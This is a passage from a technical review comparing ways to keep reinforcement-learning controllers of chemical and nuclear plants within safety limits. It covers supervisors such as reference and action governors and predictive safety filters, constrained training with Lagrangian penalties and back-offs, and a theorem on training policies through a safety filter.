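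A reference governor can limit quantities that no controller regulates. Dave and colleagues' reactor has control loops for its power and for the core's inlet and outlet temperatures, but none for the secondary circuit. When the power fell by 40% without a governor, the heat exchanger's secondary-side outlet temperature rose by about 6 °C. The governor limits such changes by restricting how far the power setpoint moves. In their example, the operator asks for 60% power and the governor lowers the setpoint only to 65%. Operators can also bypass the governor and leave the underlying loops running, so it is easy to add to an old plant.

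With several setpoints, a single $\kappa$ holds all of them back when any one request is unsafe. The command governor instead solves a small quadratic program to find the admissible combination of setpoints closest to the requested one. In *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm*, Dave, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this on a simulated molten salt loop with one setpoint for flow and one for temperature. They identified the model from data and imposed an upper limit on one outlet temperature and a lower limit on another. The governor kept both temperatures within their limits, even in a run where the lower limit rose by 2 °C during operation.

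Working through setpoints gives the policy less freedom. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* that a reference governor suits only a higher-level planning policy above a fixed controller that already stabilises the plant. This controller also narrows the choice of actions. With the simplified reactor at 9.5, the admissible setpoints run from 9 to 10, which corresponds to coolant settings between −2 and −1.8. The safe set would allow any coolant setting between −2 and −0.9.

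Mao and colleagues accept this narrowing in their safety governor to simplify the calculation. Their policy is a neural network that outputs actions. From the actions that a fixed linear controller would take for some admissible setpoint, the governor picks the one closest to the network's proposal. With the reactor at 9.5 and a proposal of +1, this rule would give −1.8.

### The action governor

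The action governor applies the calculation from the safe-set example directly. Engineers compute the safe set in advance, and at each step the supervisor chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the next state inside the set:

$$\min_{u}\; |u - \hat u| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |u| \le 2, \quad |1.1\,x + 0.5\,u| \le 10.$$

Mathematicians call this a projection. For the simplified reactor, it doesn't require a solver. On the hot side, the corrected action is the smaller of $\hat u$ and $20 - 2.2x$, which is again −0.9 at $x = 9.5$. A solution always exists at the next step because, by definition, every state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the plant in the set.

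All the difficulty is in computing the set, and the direction of the calculation matters a good deal. Li and colleagues work backwards from failure. They start with the states that already violate a limit, add those from which a violation at the next step is unavoidable, then add those from which the plant cannot escape this larger group, and so on. The remaining states are safe. On the reactor, the first round rules out temperatures above 11.82, the second those above 11.65, and the fiftieth those above 10.02.

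The boundary never quite reaches 10, and the same can happen on other plants. Li and colleagues stop after a sufficiently large number of rounds. But the set that remains after fifty rounds still contains 10.01, a temperature from which the reactor is bound to overheat after 56 steps. Stopping early leaves unsafe states in the set, so engineers would have to check the final set or shrink it slightly before using it.

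Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by building the safe set outwards from states known to be safe. One of their methods starts with safe steady states, then adds any state from which a simple controller brings the plant into the set without violating a limit. If the calculation stops early, the set is smaller than it could be, but every state in it is still safe. For linear models they use a quicker method, which takes the reference governor's admissible pairs and keeps only the state from each pair. With the controller $u = -0.4x + 0.2v$, this recovers the reactor's safe set of $|x| \le 10$ almost exactly. The controller is used only to calculate the set and doesn't have to run the plant.

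The general version also relaxes the requirement on the set. The plant may leave the set temporarily if a simple fallback controller is certain to bring it back without breaking a limit on the way. This controller takes over whenever no action leads directly into the set. Such sets are easier to find and store, but the supervisor then depends on a working fallback controller in normal use.

#### Barrier functions

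A related family of supervisors, based on control barrier functions, also limits how quickly the plant may approach the edge of the safe set. For the reactor, let $h(x) = 1 - |x|/10$, which is 1 at the operating point and 0 at the edge. The supervisor might allow $h$ to lose at most half its value in one step. At 9, $h$ is 0.1, so the next value must be at least 0.05 and the next temperature at most 9.5. The supervisor then changes a proposed action of +1 to −0.8, whereas the action governor would have allowed +0.2. Because it slows the approach to the limit, this supervisor begins intervening earlier than the action governor.

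Fang and colleagues warn that a barrier-function supervisor can have no permitted action left when the input is also limited. In the reactor, if engineers built $h$ from the 12 K limit instead of the safe set, the supervisor would let the temperature rise from 11.6 K to 11.8 K. At the next step, the same rule would allow at most 11.9 K, but even full cooling would lead to 11.98 K.

### What each design needs

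The table applies the three main designs to the same situation, with the simplified reactor at 9.5.

| | Predictive safety filter | Reference governor | Action governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it corrects | The action | The setpoint | The action |
| Calculated in advance | A small terminal set and its fallback controller | The admissible pairs of state and setpoint | The whole safe set |
| Calculated at each step | A plan of $N$ actions | One number, or a small program for several setpoints | One action |
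| Existing stabilising controller | Not needed on the plant | Must be running | Not needed for an invariant safe set |
| Result at 9.5 | A proposal of +1 becomes −1.92 with $N = 25$; there is no solution with $N = 20$ | Setpoints from 9 to 10, which means coolant from −2 to −1.8 | A proposal of +1 becomes −0.9 |

Mao and colleagues measured online computing time on a system with two states. Fifty steps of ordinary predictive control took 1.21 seconds with a horizon of 1 and 8.53 seconds with a horizon of 10. Their own governor took 1.20 seconds. It covered a region of states about as large as that of predictive control with a horizon of 3, but considerably smaller than that with a horizon of 10. A predictive safety filter has the same kind of constraints as predictive control, so its computing time should grow similarly with the horizon.

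These differences matter for a robot that needs a new command every few milliseconds, but very little for a chemical plant, since 8.53 seconds over fifty steps is only 0.17 seconds per step. In process control, the choice tends to depend on the work done in advance. If the model has only a few states, engineers can compute the whole safe set, and the action governor then interferes least. As the number of states grows, that computation becomes impractical and the predictive filter becomes the better option, although it sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. A reference governor makes most sense where the existing loops work well and the policy only needs to choose their setpoints.

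The predictive filter also handles changing limits best, because it may not need a new set. Lowering the reactor's ceiling from 12 to 11 changes a few numbers in $b$, and the terminal set of $|x| \le 5$ remains valid.

### Replacing the solver with a learned function

Several recent papers train a neural network to do the supervisor's online calculation faster, especially on small embedded processors and with long horizons or nonlinear models. The danger is that the supervisor is there because the neural network it checks can't be trusted, and the network inside the supervisor may also make mistakes. Whether the approach is useful therefore depends on what that network learns and what can still be proved afterwards.

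Yin and colleagues keep the form of the quadratic program but learn its parameters. The ordinary filter gets $H$ and $b$ from the process model, whereas theirs uses reinforcement learning to find $H$, along with a matrix and a vector that turn the measured state into $b$. The network then runs a fixed number of solver iterations, typically ten, instead of continuing until the solver converges. Training penalizes the filter for violations and for changing the proposed action, and rewards it for leaving the action unchanged.

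The result is still a quadratic program, so it can be tested mathematically after training. To certify the filter, Yin and colleagues check whether, for every state in a chosen set and every possible proposal, the filter's action keeps the next state in that set. They do this by searching for the worst case. The exact search is hard, so they propose an easier, relaxed version that bounds the worst case. If the bound shows no violation, the filter is safe for all later steps too.

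Two conditions of the certificate weaken the paper's description of the filter as model-free. The certificate uses $A$ and $B$, so engineers still need the process model, if only at the end. It also assumes that the solver reaches the exact optimum, but the fast version stops after a fixed number of iterations. Running the solver to convergence satisfies this assumption but is slower. The paper reports how often violations occurred in the experiments, but it does not report a completed certificate for any of the filters.

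Those experiments gave mixed results. The most relevant one for process control is a simulated system of four connected water tanks. With the noisiest controller and no filter, 49% of the steps violated a limit. Both the learned filter and the conventional predictive filter prevented all violations in 100 episodes, but the conventional one changed the controller's actions much less, with a total squared correction of 9.3 against 25.3. The learned filter needed about 21,500 arithmetic operations per step, 120 times fewer than the conventional filter's 2.57 million. But a processor doing a billion operations a second would finish 2.57 million in under three milliseconds, so the time saved is of no use on a water tank.

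The learned filter did better on a cart balancing a pole. At the highest noise level it again had no violations, while the conventional filter's solver found no solution. This may be partly because the conventional filter used a linearised model of a nonlinear system, but it also failed on a simple linear system, where the noise affected only the proposed actions. A filter with an exact model, a valid terminal set and a feasible starting state always has a solution, so the baseline probably lacked one of the three. Yin and colleagues attribute its failures to a short horizon that lets the system drift into states from which it cannot recover, which a terminal set is meant to prevent.

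Other work keeps the original filter and approximates its output. In a temperature-control simulation, *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) found that the approximation took between a tenth and a hundredth of the exact filter's computing time and followed the target temperatures about as well. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) approximates a complete predictive controller and constructs the approximation so that its error stays below a preset bound, which the rest of the design can then allow for.

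*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a network to learn the safe set as a function that measures how close a state is to the set's edge. With one or two inputs, the supervisor can then work without a solver by testing the proposed action and, if it fails, trying other settings on a grid. However, the plant is guaranteed only to converge to within a small distance of the safe set, not to stay inside it.

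In an unstable process, that distance can determine whether the state is recoverable. If the simplified reactor's set is $|x| \le 10$ and a small error lets the temperature reach 10.05, no permitted action can bring it back. Engineers would have to choose a smaller set, say $|x| \le 9$, so that a state slightly outside it is still recoverable.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) does the proof before deployment. A network learns which states are safe under a fixed fallback controller, and a verification program then formally checks the learned function. At run time the supervisor predicts the next state, evaluates the network and either passes the policy's action or switches to the fallback controller. This takes very little computation, but switching can change the action more than a minimal correction would. On the simplified reactor at 9.5,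 a fallback controller of $-0.4x$, clipped at the coolant's limit, would apply −2 when −0.9 would have been enough. The proof is also about a network that approximates the plant under the fallback controller, so it holds for the plant itself only with a margin for the approximation error.

A supervisor can also leave the safety calculation unchanged and use learning only to choose among safe actions. This can help because making the smallest correction now does not always minimize the total correction over time. Suppose a policy on the simplified reactor always proposes +1. From 9.5, the action governor corrects the first action by 1.9 K and lets the reactor reach 10. It must then apply −2 at every step, a correction of 3 K each time, for as long as the policy keeps proposing +1. Over the first 25 steps, its corrections total 73.9 K. Full cooling from the start would take slightly more correction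 over those steps, 75 K, but would bring the reactor down to 4.6, where holding it takes only 1.9 K of correction per step.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of these future corrections to the supervisor's program as a condition that the solver may relax. The safety constraint remains exact, so a bad estimate can cause unnecessary corrections but not an unsafe action. If the smallest correction already satisfies the learned condition, the supervisor applies it unchanged. The supervisor makes fewer corrections here because it keeps the reactor more than 5 K cooler than the policy would. On a plant that earns more when it runs hot, this may mean less product.

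## The case for building safety into training

A policy that always calls for more heat can run behind a supervisor indefinitely, but the supervisor has to correct it at every step. Training can instead teach the policy to stay within the limits on its own. This approach has four claimed advantages: the policy learns to keep clear of a limit instead of running up against it, the finished controller needs no process model, it solves no optimisation problem online, and the approach extends to processes too large for anyone to compute a safe set.

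Keeping clear of limits is the most important of the four advantages. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* that the safe action closest to the policy's proposal is not necessarily the best one. When the simplified reactor was at 9.5 K, the smallest correction took it to 10 K, where only full cooling could hold it. A policy that had learned the limits could have levelled off at 8 K, with some cooling in reserve.

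Pan and colleagues' approach needs a process model for initial training, though not at run time. This qualifies their objection that supervisors bring back the need for a model, when reinforcement learning was attractive because it did without one.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) claims that its policy takes less than a second to compute, but few chemical plants need that speed.

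Bloor and colleagues note in their survey that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. A neural network can take these as extra inputs, but a larger state space also makes learning harder, and a predictive safety filter does not need the full safe set either.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most of this work starts from the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance. At each step the plant incurs an operating cost $c_t$, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and a constraint cost $d_t$, for example 1 if the mixture is above 355 K and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

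$$\min_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t d_t\Big].$$

The number $\kappa$ is the budget for violations. With several limits, each has its own constraint cost and budget.

Suppose the undiscounted constraint cost is 1 for every batch that breaks a limit. A budget of 0.01 then permits an average of ten bad batches in a thousand. A reactor that runs four-hour batches all year completes about 2,190, so about 22 could overheat. An excess of 1 K also counts the same as one of 50 K, unless engineers make $d_t$ grow with the size of the violation.

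Discounting can loosen the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and six-second steps, a violation one hour into a run counts 0.24% as much as an immediate one. A policy could overheat the reactor for one step at that point in every run and use less than a quarter of a 0.01 budget.

The phrase "in expectation" also has two meanings here. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues say that satisfying a limit in expectation means, very loosely, violating it half the time. That applies to a limit on the average temperature, because if the average sits at the limit, about half the batches will exceed it.

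A limit on the expected number of violations can be much stricter. The probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, a fact that Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) use in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 expected violating steps per batch therefore ensures that at least 99% of batches have no violations. With discounting, their derivation needs $\gamma$ to be above about 0.9974 for runs of 2,250 steps.

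### The Lagrangian method and fixed penalties

Reinforcement learning algorithms minimise a single total, so they can't handle the budget directly. The Lagrangian method puts a price $\lambda$ on violations and adjusts it until the policy meets the budget:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_\pi \; J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Policy update. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and train the policy on the combined cost $c_t + \lambda d_t$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
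2. Multiplier update. Estimate $J_C$ from recent runs and change the price to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \kappa)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under.

The price usually changes more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to one price before it faces the next.

Suppose that holding a reactor $m$ kelvin below its limit loses $m$ units of product per batch, and that a share $e^{-m}$ of batches still breaks the limit. If each of those batches carries a penalty of $\lambda$ units, the best margin is $\ln\lambda$, and a share $1/\lambda$ of batches breaks the limit. If training starts with a penalty of 20, the policy keeps a margin of 3.0 K and 5% of batches break the limit. With an allowed share of 0.01 and a step size of 5,000, the penalty then jumps to 220. The margin widens to 5.4 K, and only 0.45%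 of batches break the limit. The penalty then falls to 193, then 169, and eventually settles at 100, where the margin is 4.6 K and exactly 1% of batches break the limit.

Engineers who use a fixed penalty leave out the multiplier update and choose $\lambda$ themselves. In this example, a guess of 20 would give five times the permitted number of violations, and a guess of 1,000 would waste 2.3 units of product per batch. On a real process nobody knows the formula that connects the penalty to the violations, so engineers have to train several policies to find a good value.

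### Constrained Policy Optimization

Before the Lagrangian method in this example reached its final penalty weight, it used a policy that broke the limit in 5% of batches. Those violations are harmless in a simulator but not on a plant. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep every intermediate policy close to the allowed violation rate as well.

At each update, their algorithm uses data from the current policy to estimate how well a new one would perform and how much constraint cost it would incur. These estimates are accurate only for policies similar to the current one, so the algorithm searches within a *trust region*, which contains the policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by no more than a set amount $\delta$ on average. It then chooses the policy with the best estimated performance among those in the region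 whose estimated constraint cost is within the budget.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the true constraint cost of the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the future constraint cost could change, in the worst state, if the new policy replaced the old policy for one action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If the constraint cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound provides no useful limit once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.07.

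Achiam and colleagues therefore claim only that their policies nearly satisfy the constraints. They also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the budget if the first one was, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice. Their experiments used simulated walking robots. The algorithm is still used as a reference point, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as bounding both the violation and the loss of performance at each update. Both bounds apply to averages over many runs, so neither rules out a violation at a particular step.

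### Back-offs for batch processes

Research on batch processes has mostly turned to chance constraints, which require a whole batch to stay within its limits with a stated probability. The usual tool is a *back-off*, a safety margin that makes the limit used in training stricter than the real one. In the simplest version, engineers simulate many batches and choose the margin so that the 99th percentile of the results lies on the real limit. If that percentile is 6 K above the average, a policy with a 420 K limit has to aim for an average of 414 K. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues use this version in *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*.

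A policy trained with a new margin behaves differently, which changes the spread of its results. Petsagkourakis and colleagues therefore adjust the margins over several rounds. They first train a policy without margins, simulate 1,000 batches with random variations, and compute initial margins from the spread. Then they scale the margins up or down, retrain the policy, and count again how many batches stay within the constraints. A search algorithm chooses each new scale from the results so far. Their examples needed at most 13 rounds, and each round started from the previous policy.

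They also account for chance in the simulations. To be 99% confident that at least 99% of batches stay within the limits, at most two of the 1,000 simulated batches may break one. With three, the upper 99% confidence bound on the true violation rate would be just above 1%.

The test process grows a cyanobacterium that makes phycocyanin, a blue food colouring. The policy sets the light and the inflow of nitrate, and must limit the nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass. In one version, the equations are known but some constants are uncertain, and in the other, the policy trains on a statistical model fitted to only eight batches.

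Pan and colleagues use the same process and add a reactor in which one of the reactions gives off heat. Its temperature must stay below 420 K for safety. Their method trains one network to predict the total future reward of each action, and another for each limit to predict the worst violation still to come in the batch. They compare this with a car approaching a wall, which can be going too fast to stop long before it hits the wall. Like the safe set, these predictions can be used to reject an action whose harm appears only several steps later. But the networks learn them from simulated runs, and nothing guarantees that they are right.

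The table gives the results of all four experiments, which were simulations.

| Experiment | Target for clean batches | Clean batches without and with back-offs | Loss of product from back-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, known equations | 99% | 51% and 100% | 2.4% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, fitted model | 95% | 24% and 97% | 10.5% |
| Pan and colleagues, phycocyanin | 99% | 18% and 99% | 1.8% |
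| Pan and colleagues, heated reactor | 90% | 56% and 91% | 21.8% |

Back-offs work in these simulations, sometimes with little loss in performance. But the heated reactor, the hard case, lost over a fifth of its product and still broke a limit in 9% of batches, which would be nearly 200 batches a year if it ran continuously. No plant could rely on that policy alone to keep the temperature below a safety limit.

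Pan and colleagues also report that nonlinear model predictive control broke a limit in 66% of the heated reactor's batches. Their controller used the average values of the uncertain constants and had no back-offs, although predictive controllers can use them too. Their reinforcement learning policy failed in 44% of batches without back-offs, so the comparison is better evidence for back-offs than for reinforcement learning.

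Their method also gives up a claimed advantage of training, because at each step it must run a small search for the action with the highest predicted reward among those its networks predict to be safe. The search took 0.03 seconds and predictive control took 0.4 seconds, both far less than the 24 minutes between control actions in the heated reactor.

A probability estimated on a model applies to the plant only if the model reproduces the plant's variations. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) therefore trains a policy on a fitted model and tests it separately on the uncertain process the model represents. The paper gives a small mismatch between the model and the process as one possible reason for differences in the results.

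### A nuclear plant that follows demand

Sun and colleagues applied the Lagrangian method to a simulated nuclear reactor like the one for which Dave and colleagues designed a reference governor. The policy chooses the plant's power output, and its reward depends on how closely this matches the changing demand on the grid. The policy incurs a constraint cost whenever the temperature at the heat exchanger's secondary inlet falls too low or the temperature at the outlet rises too high.

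The detailed simulator took days to compute a single load change, so Sun and colleagues fitted a much faster model to its output and trained the policy on 21,600 simulated episodes. The penalty weights for both violations started at zero and could only rise. Early policies followed demand and broke the limits, while later ones gave up some output to respect them. Never lowering the weights makes training more stable, but it can leave the policy too cautious. In the reactor margin example, the weight would have stayed at 220 instead of settling at 100.

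On 30 test episodes, the policy trained with the Lagrangian method was outside a limit 0.15% of the time, or about three steps in an episode of 2,250. With fixed penalties, the figure was 37% for a penalty of 0.1, 0.33% for 0.4 and 0.49% for 0.5. A well-chosen fixed penalty did almost as well, so the main benefit of the Lagrangian method was that it saved the work of finding one.

The policy performed less well when transferred to the detailed simulator. After training, Sun and colleagues added a safeguard that restricted how much the policy could change the power at each step. The policy followed demand until the inlet temperature approached its limit. Then its actions began to oscillate, and other parts of the plant became unstable. Sun and colleagues suspect that the fast model was the cause, as they had fitted it only to smooth changes in power. The policy had learned to respect limits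 in that model, but in the detailed simulator it behaved worst near a limit, where safe control matters most.

### Offshore gas compression

More recently, Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) used penalties in *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*. They simulated an offshore platform that separates carbon dioxide from natural gas, exports the gas and reinjects the carbon dioxide. Several groups of compressors share pipework, so a change in one affects the others. The policy observes 28 variables and adjusts five setpoints, one for flow and four for pressure. The conventional controllers and protection systems keep running underneath it.

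The reward includes penalties for compressor discharge temperatures above a limit, which ranges from 390 to 440 K depending on the stage. The penalty is small until the temperature exceeds the limit by 5 K, then becomes steep. Training took 600,000 steps and 77.5 minutes on an ordinary workstation.

In the test, gas flow suddenly increased by 20 kg/s. The policy reduced the total tracking error by about 54% compared with fixed setpoints, and it came within 4–5% of nonlinear predictive control, which needed about 55 times as much computing time. But the policy exceeded the temperature limits 80–90% more often than predictive control, and its violations were about 40% larger in total. It also did worse on temperature than the fixed setpoints. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that practical use would require additional mechanisms, such as hard constraints or a supervisor.

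They attribute the violations to the soft penalties, but these can't be the whole explanation, because their predictive controller used the same objective, including the penalties, and had far fewer violations. The training may also have contributed. Each training episode covered 300 seconds, while the test disturbance came at 400 seconds. If the published settings are complete, the policy had to respond at a point in the run that it had never reached in training. Making the penalties larger would not change this, because the policy learns only from situations that occur in training.

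### The missing guarantee and the problem of unbounded disturbances

Supporters of enforcement at deployment object that none of these methods guarantees safety at each step. Researchers on constrained training, including Bloor and colleagues in their survey, largely agree. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* says that existing methods of its type can't guarantee a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints, even if they start from one that does.

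Testing can make up for this only at moderate levels of risk. Engineers need about 46,000 simulated batches without a violation to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one batch in 10,000 breaks a limit. A fast model can run that many overnight, but a simulator that takes days per run can't. Engineers would also have to repeat the test after every retraining.

The other common objection is that a new limit requires a new policy. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the policy the current temperature limits as inputs and varying them during training. The trained policy followed limits that changed mid-run. This works for values similar to those in training, but a limit on a different quantity, such as a pressure left out of training, still requires a new policy.

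Supervisors don't offer certainty either. Their guarantees assume that disturbances have a known maximum size, and for many disturbances nobody knows it. Petsagkourakis and colleagues, for example, model some disturbances with a normal distribution, which has no maximum. If real disturbances follow such a distribution, a supervisor with any finite margin will eventually fail.

How soon it fails depends on the margin. Suppose the supervisor of the stirred tank reactor allows for a forecast error of 2.5 K, and the actual errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 K. The probability that an error exceeds the margin is then about one in 3.5 million at each step, which at 14,400 steps a day means about three such errors every two years. If the margin is only 2 K, there is one roughly every two days. Each causes a violation only if the forecast was right at the edge of the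 margin, but a policy that gets more reward when the reactor is hot will often keep it there.

This reply removes the sharp contrast between a certain guarantee and a statistical one. It may even favour training in one respect, because a policy trained on large random disturbances has learned some response to them, while a supervisor may have no feasible action once its error bound is exceeded. But the probability that a supervisor keeps the plant safe depends on the errors of the process model in the region where the plant operates, and engineers can estimate it without studying the policy. For a trained policy, the probability depends on the simulator, the disturbances used in training and the particular network that training produced, so an estimate for one policy does not carry over to the next.

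## The case for using one supervisor in training and at deployment

An engineer who has built a supervisor can switch it on while the policy learns and leave it on at deployment. The cases for a supervisor at deployment and for safety in training are both framed as a choice between the two phases. A small decision problem illustrates the possible benefit of using the supervisor in both.

A plant can make each batch by one of two routes. The hot route would earn a profit of 10 but breaks a temperature limit. The cool route is permitted and earns 6. When the policy proposes the hot route, the supervisor makes the plant wait, which earns 0.

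Suppose the policy trains in a simulator without the supervisor, and the reward is the profit. The policy tries both routes and settles on the hot one, which earns 10 rather than 6. The engineer then installs the policy behind the supervisor. The policy proposes the hot route for every batch, the supervisor blocks every proposal, and the plant earns 0 until somebody retrains the policy.

When the supervisor is already active during training, the hot route earns 0 and the cool route earns 6, so the policy learns to propose the cool one. Adding the supervisor only at deployment is also safe, but the process then makes no product.

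The example shows only that such a loss is possible. The loss depends on the supervisor replacing the hot route with the worst option available. If the supervisor switched the plant to the cool route instead, both policies would earn 6. A large enough penalty for the hot route in the simulator would also prevent the loss.

### The filtered decision process and its theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, under certain conditions, training through a supervisor costs nothing in final performance. The proof uses three definitions:

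- The maximal safe set is the plant's largest possible safe set. An action is safe if the next state is certain to lie in this set.
- A perfect filter is a supervisor $\phi$ that turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged.
- The filtered decision process is the learning problem that results when the supervisor counts as part of the plant. If the policy proposes $\hat u$ in state $x$, the plant executes $\phi(x,\hat u)$, and this action determines both the reward and the next state.

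The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, that a perfect filter exists, and that the plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time. Its first conclusion is that the plant stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. The second is that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one. The third is that a policy that is optimal in the filtered process, run through the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

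The first claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards. For the third, let $V(x)$ be the highest expected total reward from state $x$ in the filtered process. It satisfies

$$V(x) = \max_{\hat u}\Big\{ r\big(x,\phi(x,\hat u)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\,\big|\,x,\phi(x,\hat u)\big]\Big\}.$$

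The maximum is over all proposals, safe or unsafe. But the filter's output is always a safe action, and every safe action is the output for at least one proposal, namely itself. The equation is therefore the same as

$$V(x) = \max_{u \text{ safe in } x}\Big\{ r(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\,\big|\,x,u\big]\Big\},$$

which describes the best policy that uses only safe actions. With a discount factor below one, this equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the two problems have the same optimal value. Since training and deployment use the same filter, the policy also earns at deployment what it earned in the filtered process.

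The theorem covers policies trained through the filter, not finished policies to which engineers later add one. The paper calls the policy "agnostic" to the filter in the sense that it receives no signal when a correction occurs, but the corrections still determine every reward and state it learns from.

The theorem sets no condition on how the filter replaces an unsafe action. The batch plant's supervisor, which replaces each unsafe action with waiting, is a perfect filter, and a policy trained through it earns the full 6. Engineers who train through the supervisor can therefore use a simple replacement rule. If they add the supervisor only after training, the choice of rule can determine whether the plant earns 6 or 0.

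Real supervisors are not perfect filters. The simplified reactor's predictive filter with a horizon of 5 limits the temperature to about 6.6 K above the operating point, although the reactor could run safely at 10 K above it. Applied to the smaller set of actions that this filter leaves unchanged, the same proof shows only that training can find the best policy within the 6.6 K limit. If the reactor earns more when it runs hotter, more training under this filter cannot recover the lost earnings.

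The theorem also requires the safe set to contain at least one state. If the disturbances have no maximum size, no state of the reactor is safe in the required sense. *Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to games between two robots and leaves guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

### When the closest safe action is not the best one

An older result appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) studied the usual supervisor, which picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes. They found that the corrected policy is not optimal in general if the policy was trained without accounting for the correction.

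Suppose a reactor has two inputs, the coolant temperature $u_1$ and the feed rate $u_2$, scaled so that one unit of either warms the mixture equally. Without a limit, the best choice would be two units of each. Any other choice loses

$$(2-u_1)^2 + 9\,(2-u_2)^2,$$

so a cut in the feed rate is much more expensive than a cut in the coolant temperature. In the present state, the supervisor allows a total of two units. The closest permitted choice to the policy's proposal is one unit of each, with a loss of 10. The best permitted choice is 0.2 units of coolant temperature and 1.8 of feed, with a loss of 3.6. The supervisor measures only distance, so it cuts both inputs equally.

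Gros and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn a value function, which estimates how well each action will perform in the long term. The controller should choose the safe action with the best estimated long-term performance, instead of choosing an unsafe action and then correcting it. This gives the best safe policy if the estimates are right for all safe actions. Wrong estimates may lead the controller to choose a poor action, but that action will still be safe.

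The estimates must also account for the limits on later actions. Suppose the batch plant's hot route begins with a strong feed and its cool route with a weak one. The supervisor permits loading either feed and intervenes only when the policy tries to heat the strong one. A value function learned without the supervisor rates the strong feed at 10 and the weak feed at 6. A controller that picks the highest-rated permitted action then loads the strong feed, and the batch earns 0. Gros and colleagues therefore also restrict the future actions in the learning calculation to safe ones.

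Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, using a gradient that shows how a small change in the action would affect performance. For linear limits, the correction in the paper removes the part of this gradient that is perpendicular to the limit. In the two-input example, with each input at one unit, the ordinary gradient would raise both. The corrected gradient would raise the feed and lower the coolant temperature by the same amount, until the inputs reach the best permitted choice.

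Without the correction, training also pushes the proposals further beyond the limit. The supervisor cancels this push in the state where it occurs. However, a neural network uses the same weights in every state, so the push can also change its actions in other states.

The two papers therefore agree. Gros and colleagues show that training without regard to the supervisor can reduce performance, and the theorem shows that training through a perfect supervisor does not reduce final performance. Gros and colleagues did not investigate the size of the loss, but expected it to depend on the problem.

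The gradient correction treats the supervisor as part of the policy, and the theorem treats it as part of the plant. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same either way. The choice does affect how easily an algorithm learns.

### Whether to store the proposed or the executed action

Many learning algorithms store each step as a record of the state, action, reward and next state, and reuse these records. Suppose the simplified reactor is at 9.5 K, the policy proposes a coolant setting of +1, and the supervisor changes it to −0.9, which takes the reactor to 10 K. The action in the record could be either the proposed +1 or the applied −0.9.

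If the algorithm stores +1, the record describes the filtered process correctly, because proposing +1 at 9.5 K leads to 10 K. The theorem covers this version, which requires no change to the learning algorithm.

If the algorithm stores −0.9, the record correctly describes the reactor itself. But the records contain no unsafe actions, so the algorithm must guess their value. If warmer coolant has earned more at every setting up to −0.9, a neural network may well extrapolate and rate +1 even higher. Li, Chu and Kalabić (2019) point out in *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained only on executed safe actions does not learn to be safe itself.

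Whenever the supervisor intervenes, the training method stores two records. One contains the executed action and its real outcome, and the other is a "virtual experience" that contains the unsafe action the policy proposed and a large penalty. The supervisor's linear process model already predicts that the proposed action is unsafe, so the policy can learn this without trying it on the plant. However, the next state in the virtual experience is the one that the safe action produced, not the one that the unsafe action would have produced, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that state's value.

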